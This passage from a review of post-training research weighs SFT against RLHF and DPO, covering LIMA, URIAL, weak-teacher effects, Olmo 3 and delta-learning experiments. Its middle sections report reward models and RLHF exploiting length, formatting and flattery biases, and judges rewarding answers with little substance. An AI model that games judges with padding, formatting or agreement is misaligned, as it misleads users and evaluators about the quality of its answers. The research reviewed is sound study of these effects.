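Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 examples and used no preference training. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. For instance, they filtered out Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person.

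Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been through RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4, whose answer they preferred in the other 57%.

This was a remarkable result for 1,000 examples, but it isn't a test of RLHF. DaVinci003 and LIMA were built on different pretrained models, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether adding RLHF would improve LIMA. Their best-controlled comparison was with a LLaMA 65B model they fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. LIMA beat it with about 2% as much data, which is good evidence that the choice of examples matters more than their number.

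Experiments on a 7B model also supported this view. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised a ChatGPT judge's helpfulness rating by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples made no clear difference. LIMA also needed few examples to learn conversation. It failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations, and on 1 of 46 after the team added 30 example dialogues to its training data.

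Zhou and colleagues concede that writing such examples takes a lot of effort and is hard to scale, and that LIMA is less robust than commercial models. An unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a bad answer. They also admit that the people who wrote the training prompts had been in contact beforehand with those who wrote most of the test prompts, so the test may have resembled the training data more than it should.

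Safety was a particular weakness. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on LIMA's examples, which raised its average harm score on a set of dangerous requests from 3.84 to 4.63. Meta's own chat version, trained with SFT and RLHF, scored 1.00.

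### Matching tuned models with a prompt

LIMA's success supports the superficial alignment hypothesis only indirectly. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked directly at what alignment changes, token by token. They had an aligned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's choice.

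Llama-2 7B and its chat version ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions, and the chat version's first choice was among the pretrained model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember", along with apologies and refusals. In one answer about Chihuahuas, the pretrained model would also have chosen the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

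The method probably understates what alignment does. The pretrained model is always given the aligned model's answer so far, so it can score well by continuing a good answer that it might never have started. A few tokens can also matter a great deal. In a 300-token answer, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and a single "cannot" near the beginning can determine whether the model helps at all.

Lin and colleagues then asked whether a prompt could supply those missing tokens. Their method, URIAL, leaves the pretrained model unchanged and puts about 1,000 tokens of fixed text before each question: some general instructions and three example answers. The examples greet the user, set out numbered points and usually end with a friendly summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety, with these averages:

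| Pretrained model | URIAL prompt | SFT version | RLHF version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 4.33 | 4.46 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 | not tested |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.74 | not tested | 4.67 |

A bare prompt template gave Llama-2 7B a score of 2.90, so three examples closed most of the gap. The style of the examples seems to have mattered a lot, because a prompt with plainer examples scored 3.18. The first row also contains a rough comparison of SFT with RLHF. The SFT version is Vicuna, which another team trained on conversations with ChatGPT. It almost exactly matched Meta's RLHF version, though it was rated more helpful (4.43 against 4.10) and less safe (4.60 against 5.00).

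URIAL's scores are harder to interpret as evidence about RLHF. They could mean that the tuned models were no better than a well-prompted pretrained model, or that the judges gave high marks to anything that looked like a ChatGPT answer. Lin and colleagues modeled their examples on ChatGPT's habit of making lists, which they thought it had probably learned from human feedback. URIAL may therefore show that a prompt can easily copy a style that another developer has already found through RLHF.

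Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for SFT or RLHF. They say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning, and the open models they tested were weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL.

### How a weak teacher inflates the gain

The most direct evidence for this view comes from Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They noticed that for popular open models, the teacher in SFT was often GPT-3.5, while the critic, which chose between answers in preference training, was usually the stronger GPT-4. They suspected that the gains came from GPT-4 rather than from preference training itself.

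A mismatch like this can inflate the apparent gain as follows:

1. SFT trains the model to imitate GPT-3.5, so its answers are unlikely to be much better than GPT-3.5's.
2. GPT-4 compares pairs of answers. Its choices carry information about good answers that the SFT data didn't contain.
3. DPO trains the model on those choices, and its win rate rises on a benchmark that GPT-4 also judges.
4. The developers compare the two checkpoints and credit preference training with the whole increase. But only the later checkpoint has learned anything from GPT-4.

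The remedy is to use GPT-4 in training both the SFT-only model and the model that also gets DPO. Sharma and colleagues trained three sets of models on the same prompts, which came from about 46,000 exchanges that ChatGPT users had shared online. The first set had SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. The second had SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 as the critic. The third had only SFT, but on GPT-4's answers.

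On the first version of AlpacaEval, DPO raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers for most of the pretrained models. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did at least as well as DPO for every model. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. The strong SFT results are surprising because the critic and the benchmark's judge were the same model with the same instructions, which should have favored DPO.

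Sharma and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as both teacher and critic, and the benefit of DPO almost disappeared. The experiment compared two ways to use a fixed set of prompts, whereas most developers add preference training to a model that has already had SFT on all the prompts. This difference may matter little, since SFT on all the prompts was barely better than SFT on 10% of them in their test with Llama 7B.

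These experiments used DPO, but in an appendix Sharma and colleagues also tried PPO with Mistral 7B. PPO gained at most 3.4 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 14.4 for DPO, and scored roughly 20 points below SFT on GPT-4's answers. They had little computing power for PPO and think this may explain its poor results, so the experiment is weak evidence about RLHF with ample computing power.

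Sharma and colleagues use a toy problem to illustrate one possible reason imitation could beat training on the judge's own preferences. The problem has 100 possible actions, ranked by reward. The teacher's actions center on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. SFT copies the teacher and lands near the 80th. Preference training compares pairs of the student's own actions, few of which are good. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 used here, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies an action's probability relative to another's by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148, but an action that started out a million times rarer is still rare afterwards. A lower $\beta$ would boost it further, but would rely more on a reward model that has seen few such actions.

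This can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiments with chat models one answer in each pair came from the teacher, so the pairs did contain strong answers when GPT-4 was the teacher. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some pretrained models may respond weakly to preference training. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% when it learned from pairs built with its own answers and only 47.6% with pairs built with Mistral 7B's, while Mistral 7B reached 68.5% even with Llama's pairs.

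### Human feedback is a different case

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback, where they regard the gains from RLHF as well documented. People find it easier to judge answers than to write them, but GPT-4 can write an answer about as easily as it can compare two. Writing one is often cheaper, because a comparison requires GPT-4 to read both answers.

The two camps disagree less about the mechanism than it first appears. Supporters of RLHF see human-written SFT data as, in effect, a weak source of training examples, and the dispute is over whether a better source is available. No better source was available for InstructGPT, and the gain from RLHF was useful even if ideal examples would have matched it. A developer today can often get answers from a stronger model, but that model has usually had preference training itself. GPT-4 had been through RLHF, so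 SFT on its answers may pass on the benefits of RLHF without repeating it. The new model then doesn't need its own preference training, but the field as a whole still does, and this approach offers little to a developer whose model is already the strongest.

Strong models now write most SFT answers, so a weak teacher probably explains RLHF's gains less often than it did in 2023. Checking this requires knowing which model wrote the SFT answers and which person or model supplied the preferences. A more direct test is to run SFT on the preferred answers, as Olmo 3's developers did.

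### Is alignment superficial?

Later work has challenged the strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasingly large sets of examples for mathematics, coding and other tasks. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning kept improving as they added thousands more.

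They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On a test of such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's own judging instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. This weakens the case for LIMA, which rests on win rates. It weakens the broader claim for supervised data much less, since the copy that did better at mathematics was also trained with SFT alone.

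Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They trained only the final layer of a pretrained Llama-2 model to imitate the chat version. That layer turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. The training captured all the chat version's improvement in safety, but on average only 58% of its improvement in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. In one example, the altered model set out a shopping problem correctly, step by step, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

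Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that there's no reason to limit "superficial" to the last layer. They propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help:

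$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \big\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\big\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. The hypothesis is then that short programs are enough for many difficult tasks. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems, and one of about 150 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. Much longer programs hardly improved on that, which is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that the last few points are hard to gain.

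These figures support the premise that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining. They aren't evidence for SFT over RLHF, because the length of a program doesn't measure how hard it is to find. A small set of ideal examples might take a lot of searching to find, and preference training could be one way to search. The study also scored all three main tasks automatically, so it provides no evidence about judges' ratings.

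The hypothesis still has followers, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that alignment mostly changes early and stylistic tokens. Others keep the idea but drop the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), Lambert compares a pretrained model to a Formula 1 car, which a team can make much faster during a season without replacing the chassis or engine. He thinks LIMA was right that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise scores on benchmarks like AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. But he says these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks, where drawing out a model's latent knowledge can take far more than a change of style.

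In the newest evidence, SFT plays a surprisingly small role. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained a 1B model on school mathematics, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The model solved 43.6% of problems after SFT on correct solutions and an average of 13.8% after SFT on only corrupted solutions. After reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, both reached about 60%. Starting with SFT on eight three-line examples with wrong sums worked even better, reaching 69.3% after reinforcement learning, while reinforcement learning with no SFT reached only 35.0%. In this setting SFT taught little more than a format, as the hypothesis predicts, but that was not nearly enough on its own. However, the reward came from checking answers, and a reward model trained on preferences might not have corrected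 the reasoning as well.

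## The view that RLHF mainly teaches what judges reward

Some researchers think RLHF mostly teaches a model to write in a way that judges like, and that the content of its answers improves much less than the scores suggest. They argue that raters slightly favor answers that are long, neatly formatted or agreeable, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to use these features as a proxy for quality. RLHF then pushes the chat model towards these features much harder than the raters' slight preference would justify, and a judge with similar preferences gives the new model a higher score.

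### Slight preferences among raters

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three preference datasets. The longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to general questions, and 59.6% of the time in a set of technical answers ranked by Stack Exchange upvotes. The rate was 63.1% in RLCD, a set of dialogues for which a model was asked to write both good and bad replies.

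Judges also tend to choose answers with more formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training set for reward models. When only one answer used a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that in about 50,000 votes from LMArena, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. The winners also contained more bold type, lists and exclamation marks.

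These counts don't separate a taste for length or lists from a taste for the extra content a longer answer may contain. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. Three people then compared the two versions for each of 100 questions per feature. On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12). People liked added list structure but were about evenly split on added agreement with the user. The first step is therefore well supported for formatting, but much of the apparent taste for length may be a taste for content.

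### The reward model's shortcut

Reward models often learn much more bias than their raters have, though in principle they could learn exactly as much. If people prefer the longer answer 55.7% of the time, a reward model that matched them would score that answer only 0.23 higher under the Bradley–Terry formula.

On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues' reward model predicted people's choices only 61.5% of the time, but its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. This may be because the model remained uncertain about most pairs throughout training and, when it did become confident, usually favored the longer answer, even where people had chosen the shorter one. Length is easy to detect, whereas judging accuracy may require knowledge that a small model lacks.

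The team then removed pairs until longer answers had no advantage. The correlation with length disappeared on WebGPT, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Having less data may explain some of that fall. On the Stack Exchange answers, a balanced reward model was still right 61.9% of the time, so it had learned something besides length.

Zhang and colleagues tested how little biased data it takes to teach a reward model a shortcut. They removed formatted answers from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer always won. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs that were otherwise identical. An unbiased model would prefer it about 50% of the time.

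| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold type (%) | Prefers lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% of the data | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

Adding less than 1% of the pairs was enough to create a strong bias toward formatted answers. But the added pairs were unusually clean examples, and ordinary data would include cases where the formatted answer lost.

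More recent reward models show similar problems. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on answers the researchers had rewritten. On average, the exaggerated features correlated with the reward models' choices at +0.36 and with people's choices at −0.12. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters more than half the time. In one example of vagueness, the specific answer explains that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes by reducing visceral fat, while the vague one mentions weight, health and well-being.

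Developers can reduce these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse, which lowered the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to score quality and formatting separately. Its preference for bold type fell from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard test. The reward model had therefore learned more than formatting, and RLHF with a corrected reward might still improve a chat model.

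### How optimization amplifies the bias

RLHF can turn a slight preference into a strong habit even if the reward model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the SFT checkpoint writes a short and a long answer equally often, and the long one has the 0.23 reward advantage calculated above. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal RLHF model writes the long answer $e^{0.23/0.1}$, or about 10, times as often as the short one. Raters preferred the long answer 56% of the time, but the model now writes it 91% of the time. It can also easily raise its reward on almost any prompt by writing a longer answer, but to raise it through accuracy, it must know the answer.

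Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain from PPO came from longer answers, using a 7B Llama model that is small and old by today's standards. On WebGPT prompts, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the SFT and PPO models within each band. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT estimate is rough because few SFT answers were as long as the PPO ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain remained.

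They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content altogether:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer reaches a target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI models then compared each method's answers to 500 prompts with the SFT model's. The table gives win rates and, in brackets, average lengths in tokens.

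| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did as well as a reward model trained on preferences, within the margin of error. This is the best single piece of evidence for the skeptical view, because a win rate that can be matched by counting words is a poor measure of whether a model has learned what people want.

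However, the last two rows show that the judges rewarded more than length. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest SFT answer and training for length without a KL penalty hardly helped, although both produced longer answers than training for length with the penalty, which did help. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to write more descriptively to reach the target length. Some of what looks like a length effect may therefore be an increase in detail.

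Another of their experiments shows that RLHF can raise scores without adding length. PPO with the length-balanced reward model for Stack Exchange produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203. The judges preferred them to standard PPO's much longer answers 57% of the time.

RLHF lets a model learn from its own answers, which supporters count as an advantage, but this also helps the model exploit such biases. Zhang and colleagues trained an SFT model using a reward model biased towards bold type and lists. PPO and a repeated form of DPO, in which the model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, both increased formatting more than a single round of ordinary DPO. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the repeated version already used about as much formatting as ordinary DPO trained on 60,000.

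The same process can make answers shorter if the judge likes brevity. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) trained a 0.6B model to write short Chinese essays, using preference data from another model that had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of pairs. After DPO on 240 pairs, the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 75, even though the prompts asked for about 300. Essays also became shorter when Qian used only pairs of nearly equal length, because the conversational style that the judge liked tended to be brief. This is only one small model, but it shows that balancing a single feature of the data may not be enough to remove a bias.

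### Judges with similar tastes

A biased model scores well only if the judge shares its bias. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2's judge, pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. It chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.75% of the time, and the version with lists 75.75% of the time. Human voters also favored bold type and lists, usually less strongly, but they did not favor emojis.

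The judge and the preference data often have a common source. In *How RLHF works, part 2* (Interconnects, spring 2024), Lambert explains that GPT-4 had chosen the preferred answers in most of the popular open preference datasets. GPT-4 favored answers that resembled its own, so training on its choices made that style more likely. If GPT-4 then judges the benchmark, its preferences affect both the training and the score.

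In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested which faults lower a judge's scores most. They took a model's answers to Arena-Hard prompts, altered them all in the same way and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| More repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
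| Rewritten in a sarcastic tone | 96% |

Brevity lowered scores almost five times as much as an error did, which is striking because the rewriting model was instructed not to remove facts when compressing answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because one wrong fact changes a small part of a long answer while sarcasm affects every sentence. Human readers might also have hated the sarcastic answers.

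Feuer and colleagues also asked four judge models to rate style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness alongside an overall verdict. Across the models they tested, the overall score correlated with style at 0.999, with correctness at 0.88 and with conciseness at 0.11. They conclude that judges give style too much weight. However, judges who like an answer overall may rate nearly everything about it highly, which would also explain the high correlation with correctness.

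Their results for preference training fit the skeptical view more directly. Adding DPO to three SFT models raised their Arena-Hard scores from 4.3 to 12.4, from 9.2 to 13.8 and from 18.0 to 40.8. All three models' average scores on world knowledge tests fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Two models got slightly better at following instructions and the third got worse. Safety improved by 5.0 points for one model and by less than a point for the other two, so DPO did bring some benefit on tests with known answers.

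These judges are now old, but Bharadwaj and colleagues also found biases in Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The three models chose the flattering version of an answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They also favored vague answers much more than people did. Researchers have obtained high scores from model judges with answers that contained nothing useful.

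### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, which ranks models by human votes, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That version, labeled "experimental", was not the one Meta had released to the public. Users soon noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta said it had optimized the experimental version for conversation.

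LMArena's rules didn't explicitly forbid companies to submit one version of a model and release another. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had used the correct name for the model, but that there was no notice that the result didn't apply to the free version. The Verge, in a report archived by the AI Incident Database, argued that this practice makes rankings less meaningful.

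LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its policies and added the public version to the leaderboard. It also published more than 2,000 of the contested comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes (The Decoder, 2025). The public version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

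A fall of 30 places suggests that tuning a model for votes can greatly improve its rank, although when scores are close, a small difference can move a model many places. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the case isn't a clean test of its effect. The voters weren't necessarily mistaken either, since they may have enjoyed the experimental version more. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that benchmarks like LMArena are often skewed towards uses that don't reflect what ordinary people do in a product (quoted in Willison, May 2025). He had an obvious interest in playing down the ranking, but a vote after one short exchange is a limited guide to what people want from a model they use every day.

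### Style as part of what users want

Supporters of RLHF can accept most of this evidence and still regard the higher scores as a real gain. Cai and colleagues, for example, count a closer match with people's preferred answer style as an improvement in alignment.

Lambert defends style more forcefully in the same Interconnects article. He says people consistently value style, which is why an author can write a bestseller by retelling familiar material. He also says style is hard to separate from the information it conveys. He attributes the high Chatbot Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 chat models to their more entertaining personality, and argues that if RLHF only made models more fun, "that is delivered value". He cites Starling Beta as an example of doing this well. It rose ten places on Chatbot Arena after PPO, and although its answers became longer, he thinks the extra length helped the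 people rating them.

The evidence on structure supports this defense. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, reward models chose the more structured answer about as often as people did, and their choices differed from people's on only about 15% of pairs. Numbered steps can make instructions easier to follow, even if they add no information. A reward model that gave no weight to structure would predict people's preferences less well.

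But anyone who makes this defense concedes that a higher subjective score is not, by itself, evidence that a model knows more, reasons better or follows instructions more closely. The score's value also depends on how well the judge's preferences match those of users. They seem to match fairly well on structure but poorly on vagueness and flattery, at least when the judge is another model. Human approval is an imperfect measure too, since people may like an agreeable answer that misleads them.

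A preference for some formatting also doesn't justify unlimited amounts of it. Lambert complains that many developers took preference training too far. Their models' scores rose on AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks without a proportional improvement on Chatbot Arena, and some papers reported 7B models beating GPT-4, which he considered impossible. So he defends changes in style that users enjoy, but not every change that raises a judge's score.

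## Whether the gain comes from preferences or from better data

Besides being trained on preferences, an RLHF checkpoint has trained for longer and on more prompts than the SFT checkpoint it started from, and its preference data may come from a stronger teacher than the SFT answers did. Sharma and colleagues found that the difference in teachers alone could account for most of the gain from DPO. A fairer test starts from one checkpoint and trains one copy with SFT and another on preferences, using the same prompts and the same good answers. The second copy's only advantage is that its training data also includes a worse answer to each prompt.

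### The same answers, used in two ways

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, December 2025) reports this test on a 7B reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI that had already been through SFT. For a new set of prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. One copy of the model was trained with further SFT on the preferred answers, and another with DPO on the pairs.

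| Test | Before | After more SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of ten tests | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

Further SFT lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven of them. SFT trained the model to copy the same answers that DPO paired with worse ones, so DPO's gains must have come from more than the good answers alone.

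The experiment supports training on contrasting answers, but it doesn't show that human preferences are needed. The team assumed that the larger model's answer in each pair was better, without comparing the two. All ten tests are also verifiable, so the average score includes no judge's opinion.

It is also odd that further SFT hurt, since the model was imitating Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2 on these tests, far above the model's own score. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the earlier SFT data were better than the new answers, so the model had little left to learn from imitation. They had checked many of the earlier coding and instruction-following answers for correctness, but screened the new ones only for topic and for mentions of other developers' models.

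A second round of SFT may also harm a model regardless of the quality of the answers it is trained on. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers, which should have taught it nothing new, and its average score fell by 1.2 points. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to opinion polls, mixing the majority views of two groups in known proportions. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix could erase a model's existing lean towards one group, but DPO on a balanced mix left most of it in place. These results come from multiple-choice opinions rather than judged answers, but they suggest that SFT overwrites earlier training more than DPO does. This may also explain some of Olmo 3's 5.8-point drop.

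### Why a contrast can teach

SFT moves a model towards its examples, so a model that is already better than the examples gets worse. DPO moves the model in the direction from the worse answer to the better one, so it can become better than both.

Geng and colleagues showed this by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings barely changed the average.

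They also proved that a contrast between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in a much simpler model, logistic regression. Here each model is a vector of weights that sorts inputs into two classes, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the correct one, $\theta^*$:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\alpha)}{\pi}, \qquad \alpha = \cos(\theta, \theta^*)$$

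Suppose the student is 80% accurate, which puts it 36° away from the correct vector. One teacher is 70% accurate (54° away) and the other 60% (72° away). Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. The cosines of their angles are 0.59 and 0.31, so the difference has a component of +0.28 along the correct vector. It also contains both teachers' errors. With thousands of weights, however, those errors are mostly unrelated to the student's own, so a short step in this direction helps more than it hurts. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve this student.

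The improvement can be tiny. If all three models' errors are unrelated, the best step takes the student from 80% to about 80.2%, and a longer step makes it worse. The proof shows only that the contrast between two teachers can point in a direction that improves the student when both teachers are weaker than it, not that imitation would fail in the same setting.

The gains were much larger with language models. Geng and colleagues started from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, an open 8B model, and built preference pairs from the responses of two small Qwen models.

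| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which wrote the rejected answers | 7.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred answers | 17.8 | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| The same after DPO on these pairs | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| The same after DPO on Tülu 3's original pairs | 32.8 | 63.0 |

Strong models wrote many of the answers in the original pairs, and GPT-4o rated them, but pairs of answers from small models worked just as well. The model trained on the small models' pairs scored twice as high on AlpacaEval as the better of the models that wrote them. Learning from a stronger model's answers or ratings therefore can't explain every gain from preference training. DPO with the 3B model's answers also helped more than SFT on answers from a 72B model, but Tülu 3 had already had SFT on answers from people and strong models, so further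 SFT may have had less to add.

One experiment compares SFT and DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same preferred answers from weaker models. SFT cut the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a subjective benchmark, from 24.9 to 8.9, while DPO raised it slightly, to 26.3. Meta had already trained this model on preferences, so SFT may have undone some of that training.

People who think judges reward style can cite the 81 headings as evidence. Some of the rise from 12.2 to 36.1 may have come from DPO exaggerating small differences in length or formatting. Style can't explain the whole rise, because Tülu 3's accuracy on school mathematics also rose, from 76.0% to 83.4%.

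Using DPO to train Tülu 3 on pairs in which a 72B model's answer was preferred to a 32B or 14B model's made it worse. Both answers in these pairs were much better than Tülu 3's own, and DPO made both less likely, so Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu 3 was learning to avoid good answers.

### A test with expert judges

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (September 2026) gives preference data a much smaller role. Over about a year, seven scholars produced roughly 2,800 SFT examples and 5,400 preference pairs that reflect Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. The team added these to the general training data for a 4B model. Three of the scholars then compared answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written each one.

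| Comparison | Won (%) | Lost (%) | Tied (%) | Both failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert SFT data against the baseline | 51.3 | 14.4 | 19.8 | 14.4 |
| Expert SFT and preference data against expert SFT data alone | 28.0 | 20.9 | 36.4 | 14.7 |

The expert examples made a large difference. Length may explain some of it, since the average answer grew from 152 to 340 words and longer answers tended to win. The judges were told to value completeness, so the scholars may have wanted the longer answers. Length can't explain the small lead from adding preference data, because those answers averaged 335 words.

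This experiment tests whether a few thousand expert preference pairs add anything to expert examples. It doesn't compare SFT with RLHF, because all three models, including the baseline, also went through DPO on about 190,000 general preference pairs. The expert pairs had a weak effect, more likely because they contained little that was new than because they made up less than 3% of the DPO data. The expert examples made up only about 0.1% of the SFT data and had a strong effect. The pairs reused most of the SFT prompts, and in 91% of them an expert had written the preferred answer, so they mainly added examples of bad answers.

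The lead of 28.0% to 20.9% was not statistically significant (p = .166). If the two models were equally good, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. This doesn't show that the preference data had no effect.

The study was too small to detect a modest improvement reliably. Excluding ties and joint failures, the model with preference data won 57% of the judgments. If that were its true win rate, a test would need about 290 prompts with a clear winner to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. The study had 150 prompts, and on a quarter of them no two of the three judges gave the same verdict. The judges agreed barely more often than chance would produce, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.036, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

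The result does make a very large effect unlikely. The expert SFT data gave a 37-point lead over the baseline, and the second comparison would almost certainly have detected a lead close to that size.

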